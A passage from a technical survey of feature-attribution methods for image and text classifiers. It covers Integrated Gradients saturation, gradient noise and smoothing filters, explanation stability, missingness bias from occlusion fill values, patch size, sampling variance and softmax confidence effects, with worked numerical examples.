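with the derivatives at the current point of the path. If the output is flat, this sum is close to zero, but the individual terms need not be. A large positive term for one pixel can cancel a large negative term for another. IG adds up the terms for each pixel separately, so a stretch of the path that barely affects the output can still have a large effect on the map.

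Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on 2,500 ImageNet images in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split the path at the first point where the logit had covered 90 percent of its change from baseline to input, and scored the two parts separately. By completeness, the scores from the late part add up to only 10 percent of the change in output. But in all three networks, the absolute values of these scores had a larger sum, on average, than those from the early part.

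| Network | α at the split | Size of late scores relative to early scores | Area between curves, full IG | Area between curves, early part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.128 | 0.142 |

On Inception-v3, the full IG map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the late part and 0.63 with the early part (1 means the scores are proportional). The late part also looked noisier.

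Miglani and colleagues proposed Split IG, which keeps only the early part. To test it, they blanked out pixels from the highest score down and, separately, from the lowest score up. The area between the two output curves is larger if the ranking separates important pixels from unimportant ones. Dropping the late part increased this area for all three networks. It also made the maps slightly steadier under small random changes to the image. On Inception-v3, the largest relative change among ten random draws fell from 0.571 to 0.534.

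These improvements are modest, and the cut has a drawback. With the split at α = 0.28, the Inception-v3 scores come only from versions of the image with at most 28 percent of its contrast with the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that the network responds to strong, distinctive patterns at low α and to weaker ones as the image approaches full brightness. If so, Split IG scores the weaker patterns too low. Miglani and colleagues recommend first plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path and, if the output flattens early, comparing the full and shortened versions.

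### Other paths and weights

Later methods change the path or the weight of each point on it, which can alter the result substantially. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) points out that the path determines which regions of the model enter the explanation. Guided IG, for example, moves the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the output is irregular.

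In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that the straight-line path introduces fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, although networks are very sensitive to fine texture. Their method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns, ranked by how much of the difference each accounts for. The path introduces the largest patterns first, and the scores still add up to the change in output. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better test results than earlier path methods. They acknowledge that their ordering is optimal only for reconstructing the image, which does not guarantee faithful scores. The ordering also relies on large patterns corresponding to meaningful shapes, as they tend to in natural photographs.

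In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average IG over baselines drawn at random from the straight line. With uniform sampling, this weights the gradient at each point by α, and they show that it reduces the variance caused by gradient noise to a third. However, the scores also shrink. For a linear model they fall by half, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to about 58 percent of its original value, so the noise grows relative to the signal. The weights are also largest near the input, where saturation is most common.

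Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, deal with flat stretches more directly. At each step k along the path, they take the change in output and divide it among the features:

scoreᵢ = Σ wᵢ(k) × [S(xₖ) − S(xₖ₋₁)], with wᵢ(k) = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at step k and τ is a setting that controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a step that doesn't change the output adds nothing to any score, however large the gradients are. The drawback is that all features get the same sign at each step, even those that pull the output in the opposite direction. The method also fails to recover a linear model. For 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline and τ = 3, the value they use for images, the scores are about 0.8 and 4.2 instead of 2 and 3.

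Across eleven image networks, Myana and colleagues report maps about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, but an average lead of only 0.44 percent in faithfulness tests. Stability is easy to obtain in this method because a very large τ gives all features equal scores, which are perfectly stable but contain no information about the features. The faithfulness result is therefore more informative, and it shows little progress.

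### Noisy slopes

A gradient can also mislead where the output isn't flat. The function

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

is almost a straight line, with a ripple too small to see on an ordinary plot. Its slope, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. At x = 1 the slope is 6.6, and at x = 1.002 it is −8.9. Setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 1.008 in the first case and by 1.004 in the second.

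Computed exactly, IG gives the same result as removal here, but in practice the result depends on the number of steps. With 100 steps, using the slope at the end of each, IG at x = 1 is 0.97. With 159 steps it is 9.5, because nearly every step ends close to the same point in the ripple's cycle. The completeness check would reveal the error, since the output changes by only 1.008.

Deep ReLU networks have a similar problem. They consist of many linear pieces, and the slope jumps at each border between pieces. Myana and colleagues cite earlier work on "shattered gradients", which found that gradients come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper, so the gradient at one input is a poor guide to the gradient at a nearby one.

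Another source of noise is the way convolutional networks shrink an image. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) compared the spatial frequencies of attribution maps, averaged over 1,000 images. Gradient-based maps contained more fine, rapidly alternating detail than perturbation-based ones. In ResNet50, they traced much of this to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Backpropagation sends the whole derivative to the position of that value and zero to the others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the derivative evenly, weakened the pattern. The pattern also appeared in an untrained network, so it comes from the architecture, not from training. Striding, in which a layer skips positions, had a similar effect.

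The checkerboard is a correct derivative, because a tiny change to a value that isn't the largest in its window has no effect. A bigger change could make that value the largest, but the gradient contains no information about that.

### What the filters remove and what they blur

For the rippled line and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies has an expected value of

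1 + 10·cos(1000x) × exp(−(1000σ)²/2)

With σ = 0.01 the ripple disappears and the slope is 1, but with σ = 0.001 the score still swings between about −5 and 7. The noise therefore has to be wide compared with the ripple. The average also needs many copies, because even with σ = 0.01, 50 copies give a standard error of about 1, as large as the slope.

Averaging over Gaussian noise is equivalent to blurring the function with a smoothing kernel, as *DAVE* (2026) shows for a related method for vision transformers. SmoothGrad blurs across neighbouring inputs, which can erase real thresholds. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 just below x = 1 and 0 just above it, but with σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives 0.69 at x = 0.95 and 0.31 at x = 1.05. SmoothGrad reduces noise but does not solve saturation. At x = 2 it still gives practically 0, because the noisy copies don't reach the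 sloping part.

FORGrad, the filter that Muzellec and colleagues propose, instead blurs the gradient across neighbouring pixels, which removes high spatial frequencies before the attribution method uses it. They chose the cut-off for each network and method by maximising a faithfulness score on 1,280 images, then tested it on 1,280 others. On ResNet50, the faithfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for saliency maps, from 0.24 to 0.31 for IG and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. The filtered gradient also predicted the effect of small input changes almost as well as the original, which suggests the discarded detail contained little information about the model.

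The filter lowers the resolution of the map. In one example the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, so each light-and-dark cycle spans at least 22 pixels of a 224-pixel photograph. At a cut-off of 5, the map became too diffuse to be useful. FORGrad helped less on a vision transformer than on the convolutional networks.

Fine detail can be useful signal. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) built an attribution method that perturbs coarse and fine image content separately. On two of the five networks they tested, it worked best with more weight on the fine content. This doesn't contradict the results for FORGrad, because the method alters the images on which it computes the gradients instead of filtering the gradients themselves. But the finding suggests that analysts should choose the filter for each network and not assume that smoother maps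 are better.

### Small input changes and the 2018 comparison

The instability of the rippled line also occurs in image classifiers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that moved the classifier's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The saliency map changed markedly. To compare methods, they searched near each input x for the altered input z that maximises

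‖A(x) − A(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖

where A is the list of scores and ‖ ‖ the length of a vector. On 100 images of handwritten digits, this search found large changes for all the methods, but above all for LIME. When they added random noise to a digit instead, the maps of LIME and occlusion visibly changed the most, although the predicted probability hardly moved. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that perturbation-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

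In their tutorial, Nielsen and colleagues make a general recommendation to use gradient-based methods when robustness is a priority, and they cite only the 2018 paper for it.

The comparison had limits that affect this advice. The search for the worst case used 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, because they are slower. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so this probably understated LIME's instability. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling a method's scores doubles its measured instability. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same image can give different scores, and dividing that difference by a tiny input change produces a very large ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's result to its super-pixels, which make its maps sensitive to small changes in the image. Occlusion doesn't have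 these problems, so its result is harder to dismiss.

### Later evidence on stability

Results on photographs are different. Muzellec and colleagues added random noise to 1,280 ImageNet images and measured the distance between each image's attribution maps before and after. These are their results for ResNet50 without the FORGrad filter. HSIC and Sobol are perturbation-based methods that change several regions of the image at once.

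| Method | Family | Distance between maps (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient, at a late layer | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient | 0.42 |
| HSIC | Perturbation | 0.45 |
| Sobol | Perturbation | 0.47 |
| RISE | Perturbation | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 0.60 |
| Saliency map | Gradient | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 0.72 |

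The three most stable methods in the table and the two least stable are all gradient-based. VarGrad and SquareGrad, which are also gradient-based, both had values of 0.003. They use variances or squares of gradients, so these low values may partly reflect small attribution scores. Filtering with FORGrad didn't always help. It lowered the saliency map's value to 0.53 but raised IG's to 0.76.

Perturbation-based methods also differ in stability. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough for the correct scores to be known. SHAP was the most stable by a measure like that of the 2018 paper. LIME appeared to be the least stable overall, but its scores were the closest to the correct ones.

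The tutorial's recommendation is therefore reasonable when choosing between SmoothGrad and LIME but not between a saliency map and SHAP, so it doesn't hold for the two families as a whole.

### Why exact removal effects should be stable

Theory points the other way from the 2018 result. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the input moves from x to z, each of the two outputs that occlusion compares changes by at most L‖x − z‖, so the score changes by at most

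2L × ‖x − z‖

For the rippled line, L is 11, so moving from x = 1 to x = 1.002 can change the occlusion score by at most 0.044. The actual change is about 0.005. The gradient changes by 15.5 over the same distance. The gradient's stability depends on how fast the slope changes, and in a ReLU network the slope can jump between two nearly identical inputs.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves bounds of this kind for SHAP, RISE and methods that remove single features. The SHAP bound is loose because it grows with the number of features. With Euclidean distance, it is 2L√d for d features, or about 776L for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The bound also applies to exact SHAP values, and the approximations used in practice can add errors.

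Smoothing gives gradients a similar guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the same bound applies to SmoothGrad and C-LIME, the LIME variant with the same expected scores. The bound is proportional to the model's steepest slope, inversely proportional to the noise level σ, and independent of the number of features. Their constant of ½ seems too small for functions whose slope changes sign. For |x|, the smoothed slope changes at a rate of up to 0.8/σ, but their formula gives a maximum of 0.5/σ. The bound still scales with slope and noise in the same way for both methods, so stability depends more on how much a method averages than on whether it uses derivatives.

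### Whether an unstable map is wrong

A gradient that changes sharply between two similar inputs may accurately describe a model whose slope changes sharply. The rippled line does have a slope of 6.6 at one point and −8.9 at the other. These values are useful measures of local sensitivity, but not of the removal effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly distinguish explanations by their purpose. They consider it reasonable to keep unstable influences in an explanation used for debugging, but think that one meant for understanding both the model and what it is modelling should concentrate on features the model uses consistently for similar inputs.

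This makes it hard to blame a change in the map on the method alone. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that the usual tests confuse the stability of the method with that of the model, and proposes a measure that accounts for the similarity of the outputs.

Some researchers change the model instead. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that the fragility of gradient maps depends on how sharply the learned function curves. The paper finds that training can reduce this curvature by leading the network to flatter regions of parameter space, where small changes to the weights have less effect. Such training can make future models easier to explain, but it can't make an existing model's map more reliable because retraining produces a different model.

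For an existing model, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a guarantee that no input change within a certain radius will alter the certified map. The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified map can still give a feature the wrong credit.

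## Unnatural inputs, fill values and patch size in occlusion scores

An exact occlusion score can't jump between two nearly identical images the way a gradient can. But to compute it, the analyst has to run the model on an input that would never occur naturally. Hardly any training photographs have a grey square in the middle, and the model's response to the square becomes part of the score.

### How the blank gets into the score

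*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which VGG19, a convolutional network, classified a photograph of a bird as a ptarmigan with a probability of 0.44. Filling a patch of the bird with random Gaussian noise lowered the probability to 0.19, and filling a patch of the background instead lowered it to 0.16. The occlusion scores are therefore 0.25 for the bird patch and 0.28 for the background patch, which suggests that the background mattered more.

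To see what went wrong, let S̄ be the average output over everything that could plausibly have been in the patch, given the rest of the picture. The occlusion score then has two parts:

score = information lost + reaction to the fill

information lost = S(x) − S̄

reaction to the fill = S̄ − S(x with the patch filled)

Yi and colleagues estimated S̄ with a generative model that fills the patch with realistic contents. Filling the background patch this way hardly changed the output, so the patch held almost no information about the class, and nearly all of its 0.28 score came from the noise.

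Filling a patch makes the input off-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained. The edges and texture of the filled square influence the network's output, and the subtraction then attributes the whole change to the patch. This effect varies with the surroundings, since a black square stands out more on snow than on dark fur, so it can also change the order in which patches are ranked.

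Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which a classifier correctly detected a tumour. When they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A removal-based explanation would attribute the tumour prediction to those patches.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

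In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this systematic error missingness bias. They studied it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer of similar size. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches, blacking them out for the ResNet.

Blacking out patches of one flatworm photograph changed the ResNet's prediction to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Across the data set, blacking out a random half of each image shifted the predictions toward a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask.

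Removing half an image also removes real evidence, which would cause some errors, but two results indicate that this wasn't the main cause. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were also largely unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. A network that only lacked evidence would more likely confuse a flatworm with something similar, such as a sea slug.

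LIME is especially prone to this bias because it blanks many patches at once. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The overlap was barely higher than for random rankings. They also blacked out the top-ranked patches to see how quickly the prediction changed. LIME's ranking for this ResNet did no better than a random ranking or rankings made for other networks. However, the effect of the black patches may have hidden any real difference, so this test doesn't show that LIME's ranking was worthless.

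### Dropping tokens and training on blanks

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the analyst can remove patches by leaving out their tokens, without choosing a fill value.

With this form of removal, the transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes and often didn't change even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME's maps no longer depended on the fill colour, because there was none. Better evidence that the maps had improved is that dropping LIME's top-ranked patches now changed the predictions faster than dropping random patches or those ranked highest for the ResNet.

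This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers coped better with occlusion than convolutional networks did. Sridhar and colleagues kept the architecture the same and measured how far blanking shifts the frequencies of the predicted classes, with 0 meaning no shift. On one of their three medical image sets, hiding patches from a transformer's attention gave 0.150, versus 0.170 for black patches. They also tested XGBoost, a decision-tree method with built-in handling of missing values. Using the built-in handling made the bias worse on two of three medical tables, so a model that can accept missing features may still respond to them in a biased way.

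The other remedy is to include blanks in the training data. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with a random half of the patches removed. The ResNet's predictions became much more stable when patches were blanked, and the removal test now separated LIME's ranking from a random one. The transformer changed little. Training each of these networks took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

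### Missing words and random seeds

Leaving a word out of a sentence seems more natural than blacking out part of a photograph, but a text classifier trained on complete sentences hasn't learned what to do with gaps. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with a thought experiment. Someone trains BERT, a language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, and then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Each score is then

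P(positive | word) − P(positive | mask token)

The mask token never occurs in the classifier's training data, so those data don't determine the second probability. It depends largely on the model's starting point, the training settings and the random seed, which fixes the initial weights of the new layers and the order of the examples. Suppose "superb" gets a probability of 0.95. If one seed gives the mask token 0.5, the score is 0.45, but if another gives it 0.9, the score is 0.05. The two classifiers could give every real word the same probability and still have very different explanations.

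Hase and colleagues base this argument on earlier findings that neural networks are sensitive to the random seed even on ordinary inputs. They leave the question of how strongly the seed affects explanations in practice to later work.

They measured how different ways of removing words affect classifiers' accuracy. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten seeds each on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and grading film reviews. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random. Each method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy must come from the method.

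The two best methods were using the mask token and setting the attention mask so that the model ignores the removed tokens. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 points less accurate than using the mask token, and deleting tokens from the sequence was up to 4.72 points less accurate than setting the attention mask.

The most natural-looking method was often among the worst. It uses a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words and combines the predictions, and its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method's. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that the inputs are off-distribution, but accuracy can't distinguish that problem from plausible words that are evidence for the wrong class. If the gap in "a ___ film" is filled with "dreadful", a positive review becomes negative, and the classifier is right to change its answer.

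Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six data sets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared, though Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the seed may still have some influence. As a side effect, the model learns to guess from whatever words are left, because a copy keeps its label even when the decisive words are gone.

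### Whether an off-distribution answer is a fact about the model

Researchers disagree about what is wrong with these scores. One objection, which Hase and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues, is that when inputs are off-distribution, we can't tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input was strange.

Hase and colleagues don't accept this for a single trained model. They argue that replacing the features undoubtedly caused the change in output. A model that had seen such inputs in training might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. On this view, the score of 0.28 for the ptarmigan's background is a fact about VGG19. It may even be useful, since real images can contain noisy patches from cameras or stickers on signs.

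Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to use the features as evidence, and a score that depends partly on the random seed conveys something else. They call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

These positions are compatible. The score correctly measures what happens when noise replaces the background, and it is misleading only if someone concludes from it that the network relied on the background to recognise the bird. An engineer testing how the network handles damaged images can use the score as it stands, but someone who wants to know why the network classified the image as "ptarmigan" needs evidence that the fill itself had little effect on the output.

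*DECAF* (You, 2026) provides some evidence of how large such reactions can be. The experiment took pairs of images with the same object on different backgrounds, gradually revealed both images from an uninformative start, and compared the model's outputs at each stage. Changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80 percent, but the part of the response that matched the background's effect in the full images barely changed. Most of the increase therefore came from partial images, not from a stronger effect of the background. The paper notes that unnatural inputs are only one possible cause, since a model can also be uncertain near the boundary between two classes.

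Retraining doesn't establish what the original model relied on. Hase and colleagues criticise EVAL-X, a method that evaluates explanations using a separately trained model, because that model may work differently from the one that makes the decisions. The same criticism applies to their own remedy, retraining, unless the developer deploys the retrained model.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, MCal, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects its logits. If z is the list of logits for an input with blanked features, the corrected list is

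z′ = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary inputs and record the predicted classes.
2. Blank some of the features at random and record the logits.
3. Fit W and b so that the corrected logits predict the class recorded for the complete input.
4. Use the corrected model in place of the original one when computing LIME, SHAP or a similar explanation.

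The fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. Fitting took at most five seconds in the training runs that Sridhar and colleagues timed. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion of blanked features, because the bias depends on that proportion.

MCal was tested on eight medical data sets: three image sets, two sets of exam questions and three tables. The models were a vision transformer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost. The fill values were black patches for images, the string "UNKWORDS" for words and the column mean for tables. MCal reduced the shift in class frequencies from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image set and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one table. On the brain scans, it also made LIME and SHAP better at identifying patches that preserved the prediction on their own. Classification accuracy did not fall.

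MCal often beat retraining, though not on the brain scans. The comparison favoured MCal because it had up to 16 separate corrections, while the retrained model had to handle every proportion of blanks. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that the separate corrections explain much of MCal's advantage, since MCal with a single correction usually did worse than retraining.

The bias measure is also limited because it depends only on how often each class is predicted, so a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score. The fitting procedure also uses the original class as the target even when the blank covers the tumour, which may partly hide the loss of real evidence.

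MCal may also do little to improve simple occlusion maps. The constants in b change a class's logit by the same amount whichever patch is blank, so they can't change how the patches rank by that logit. Only the matrix W can change the ranking, by mixing in the logits of other classes.

MCal requires the logits, which many commercial models don't return. It has m² + m parameters for m classes, which is 20 for the four-class brain scans but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where overfitting becomes a risk. It also targets the skew between classes, not wrong confidence on altered inputs, which another method, ReCalX, deals with.

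### Fill values

A different fill may avoid some of the bias without changing the model. Each common fill depends on an assumption about what counts as absence.

| Fill | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | Zero is neutral for the model | Black is also a colour, and the square has visible edges |
| Mean | An average value is not evidence for any class | The mean may resemble the most common class |
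| Blur | The evidence is in the fine detail | Colours and large shapes remain |
| Noise | Random values contain no pattern | The model may associate the texture with a class |
| Generative infill | The generator knows what could plausibly be there | It may redraw the evidence |

Ancona and colleagues explain that zero is usually justified as a fill value because some networks output exactly zero when the whole input is zero. This holds if the network has no additive bias terms and its activation functions pass through the origin, and many other networks output nearly zero. But occlusion sets only part of the input to zero, so this argument doesn't justify using a black square in an otherwise normal photograph. The model also can't distinguish a blank from a real feature with the same value. If a patch of a black car is completely black, covering it with a black square changes nothing and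 the score is zero, even if the model relies on that patch.

Generative infill is meant to keep the input realistic. Yi and colleagues built a generator that samples possible contents for an 8-by-8-pixel patch based on the surrounding 24-by-24-pixel area. They run the classifier on several filled-in versions of the image and average the probabilities. For the ptarmigan photograph, this moved the high scores from the background to the bird.

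The drawback is that a good generator can put back what the analyst wanted to remove. Suppose a classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 with a patch of stripes and 0.2 without it. If the generator continues the stripes in nine out of ten versions, the average probability is 0.83 and the patch scores only 0.07, although the classifier relies heavily on the stripes. Yi and colleagues point out more generally that a patch gets a high score only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. They score patches instead of single pixels because a single pixel is very easy to predict from its neighbours.

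In SHAP, realistic infill can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the model is S(x) = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, where both average zero. For the input (1, 1), infill based on x₂ correctly restores x₁ = 1, so the expected output given only x₂ is already 1, and each feature gets a SHAP score of 0.5. These scores reflect the information in the data rather than the model's formula. Replacing missing features with their means gives scores of 1 and 0, which correctly describe the formula, but this requires running the model on inputs such as (0, 1) that never occur.

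### Disagreement between fills on flood images

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested five fills on a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. Water usually looks dark in these images because it reflects little of the signal back to the satellite. The network gives every pixel a probability of being water. To score a patch, they covered it with the fill and averaged the drop in this probability over the predicted water area outside the patch.

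The fills were the darkest value in the image channel, the mean of the land pixels, a random constant drawn from nearby values, a patch from another image, and the original pixels in shuffled order. To check the maps, Schlegel and Hänsch replaced the highest-scoring regions first and tracked how well the predicted water overlapped the true water. A smaller area under the overlap curve means the overlap fell sooner. The table gives the results for scenes with narrow rivers or small scattered patches of water.

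| Fill | What the map shows | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest value | Positive scores, generally higher on land than on water | Mostly above 0.7 |
| Mean of land pixels | Negative scores on water, with land near zero or negative | About 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Shuffled pixels | Positive scores, highest at shorelines and on small areas of water | About 0.3 |

For the same network and the same kind of river, filling a patch with the land mean suggests that its water hurts the detection of water elsewhere, while shuffling suggests that it helps. Filling with the darkest value gives most of the credit to land, probably because the fill looks like water. Placing it on land creates a false lake, which disturbs the prediction around it.

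The two remaining fills, a random patch and a nearby value, mostly gave maps like those of the land mean, because land dominates the data set and both fills are usually land as well. Replacing a region with random real data is therefore not neutral either, since it favours whatever is most common. Noise had the opposite effect in an early version of the check, where the network labelled noisy regions as water whatever they had been before.

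The low value for shuffling doesn't prove that its maps are right. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that shuffling mainly breaks up the boundary between water and land. Small areas of water consist largely of boundary, so they could get high scores for that reason alone. The check also depends on its own choice of fill, and it covered one network and 44 test images. The benchmark is still good evidence that the fill can reverse the sign of a score, but weaker evidence about which fill is best.

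### Patch size and stride

Ancona and colleagues occluded one photograph with grey squares of several sizes. The maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. A small square leaves most of the object visible, and the network can often recognise it from the rest, so each small piece seems unimportant.

Large squares make it harder to locate what affected the prediction. The flood benchmark used images of 512 by 512 pixels and squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels across. A square of 128 pixels can cover a narrow river and the land on both sides, and a single score can't separate their effects. If the river helps the prediction and the land hurts it, the effects may even cancel out. Scores also tend to grow with the size of the square, so a score of 0.1 doesn't indicate the same importance per pixel for a small square as for a large one.

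A larger square hides enough of the object to make it unrecognisable, but it also alters the image more obviously, so the larger drop in output may include a larger reaction to the fill.

The stride is the distance the square moves between positions. If it equals the width of the square, the squares form a grid, and an object can fall across the border between two of them. Halving the stride makes the squares overlap, so most pixels lie under four different squares. On a flood image with squares 32 pixels wide, this raises the number of positions from 256 to 961. The map becomes smoother, but each score still describes a whole square, so overlap can't recover detail smaller than a square.

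Super-pixels, another option, separated rivers from land better than squares did in the flood benchmark, especially when their size matched the structures in the image. But they may also bring the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attributed to them in LIME. Schlegel and Hänsch cite a 2025 comparison by Pihlgren and Främling in which segmentation and sampling could affect the explanations more than the scoring formula did.

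### Sampling variance

Occlusion with a fixed fill gives the same scores every time. LIME, SHAP and RISE usually don't, because they test only a random sample of the possible combinations of features. This variation occurs even when the model stays the same, unlike the variation in the BERT example, which came from the training seed.

An exact SHAP calculation with 20 features needs the model's output for 2²⁰ sets of features, which is more than a million. Many implementations therefore average over a random sample of the orders in which features can be added. For example, with the capped sum min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the first feature added gets all the credit, and the correct scores are 0.5 each. With ten random orders, about a third of runs will give one feature 0.7 or more and the other 0.3 or less, although their roles are identical. The scores add up to 1 in every run, so checking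 the total won't reveal the error. If the features don't interact, every order gives the same scores, so sampling causes no error.

LIME estimates its scores by regression. If each feature is present in half of the N altered copies and all copies have equal weight, the standard error of a score is roughly

2σ / √N

where σ is the typical distance between the model's outputs and the fitted linear model. For σ = 0.1, this is 0.02 with 100 copies and about 0.006 with 1,000. LIME's unequal weights make the error larger. Interactions between features increase σ, and so do erratic reactions to the blanks, so missingness bias can make LIME noisier as well as wrong.

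In RISE, even pixels that the model ignores get different scores, because some happen to be visible in more of the high-scoring copies. Suppose that the probabilities for the masked copies have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that each mask shows half of the image. For two irrelevant pixels far apart, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

√[2 × (0.3² + 0.2²) / N] ≈ 0.51 / √N

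With 256 masks, the number used for RISE in You's comparison of methods, the error is about 0.03. If the average probability is 0.03 higher when a pixel is visible, that difference would be hard to tell from chance. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. Nearby pixels share most of their error because the masks start as a coarse grid, so the noise forms smooth blobs that are easy to mistake for parts of an object.

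Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but no more accurate. It is better to run the method with several seeds and see which features consistently rank highest. Averaging the runs reduces the sampling error but not the missingness bias, because every run uses the same fill.

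## How the model's confidence changes each kind of score

When the output being explained is a probability, both gradients and occlusion can give a tiny score to a patch with strong evidence for a class, because the model is almost certain of its answer with or without that patch. The cause is the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, so this problem is separate from flat regions inside the network, where the logits themselves stop changing.

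### The softmax factor

With two classes, the probability p of the first class depends only on the difference between the two logits, D = S₁ − S₂:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−D)]

This difference is also the log-odds of the class, log[p/(1 − p)]. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂D/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If a pixel has the same influence on the logit difference in two photographs, its probability gradient is therefore about 25 times as large when the model is undecided as when it is 99 percent confident.

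Occlusion makes a much larger change to the input, but its scores also shrink when the model is confident. For example, covering a patch might lower D by 4 units of log-odds. If D was 2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and the occlusion score is 0.76. If D was 10, the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.9975, and the score is 0.0024.

The table extends the example to other methods, using a model whose log-odds are zero at the baseline and to which each patch adds a fixed positive or negative amount.

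| Score of the patch | Log-odds of 2 | Log-odds of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, on the probability | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| Occlusion, on the probability | 0.76 | 0.0024 |
| Integrated Gradients, on the probability | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| All three methods, on the log-odds | 4 | 4 |

The occlusion score shrinks less than the gradient × input score because covering the patch moves the model's output towards the steeper part of the curve. The IG score shrinks least because IG scores must add up to the change in probability from the baseline, here from 0.5 to almost 1, and the patch gets 40% of that change.

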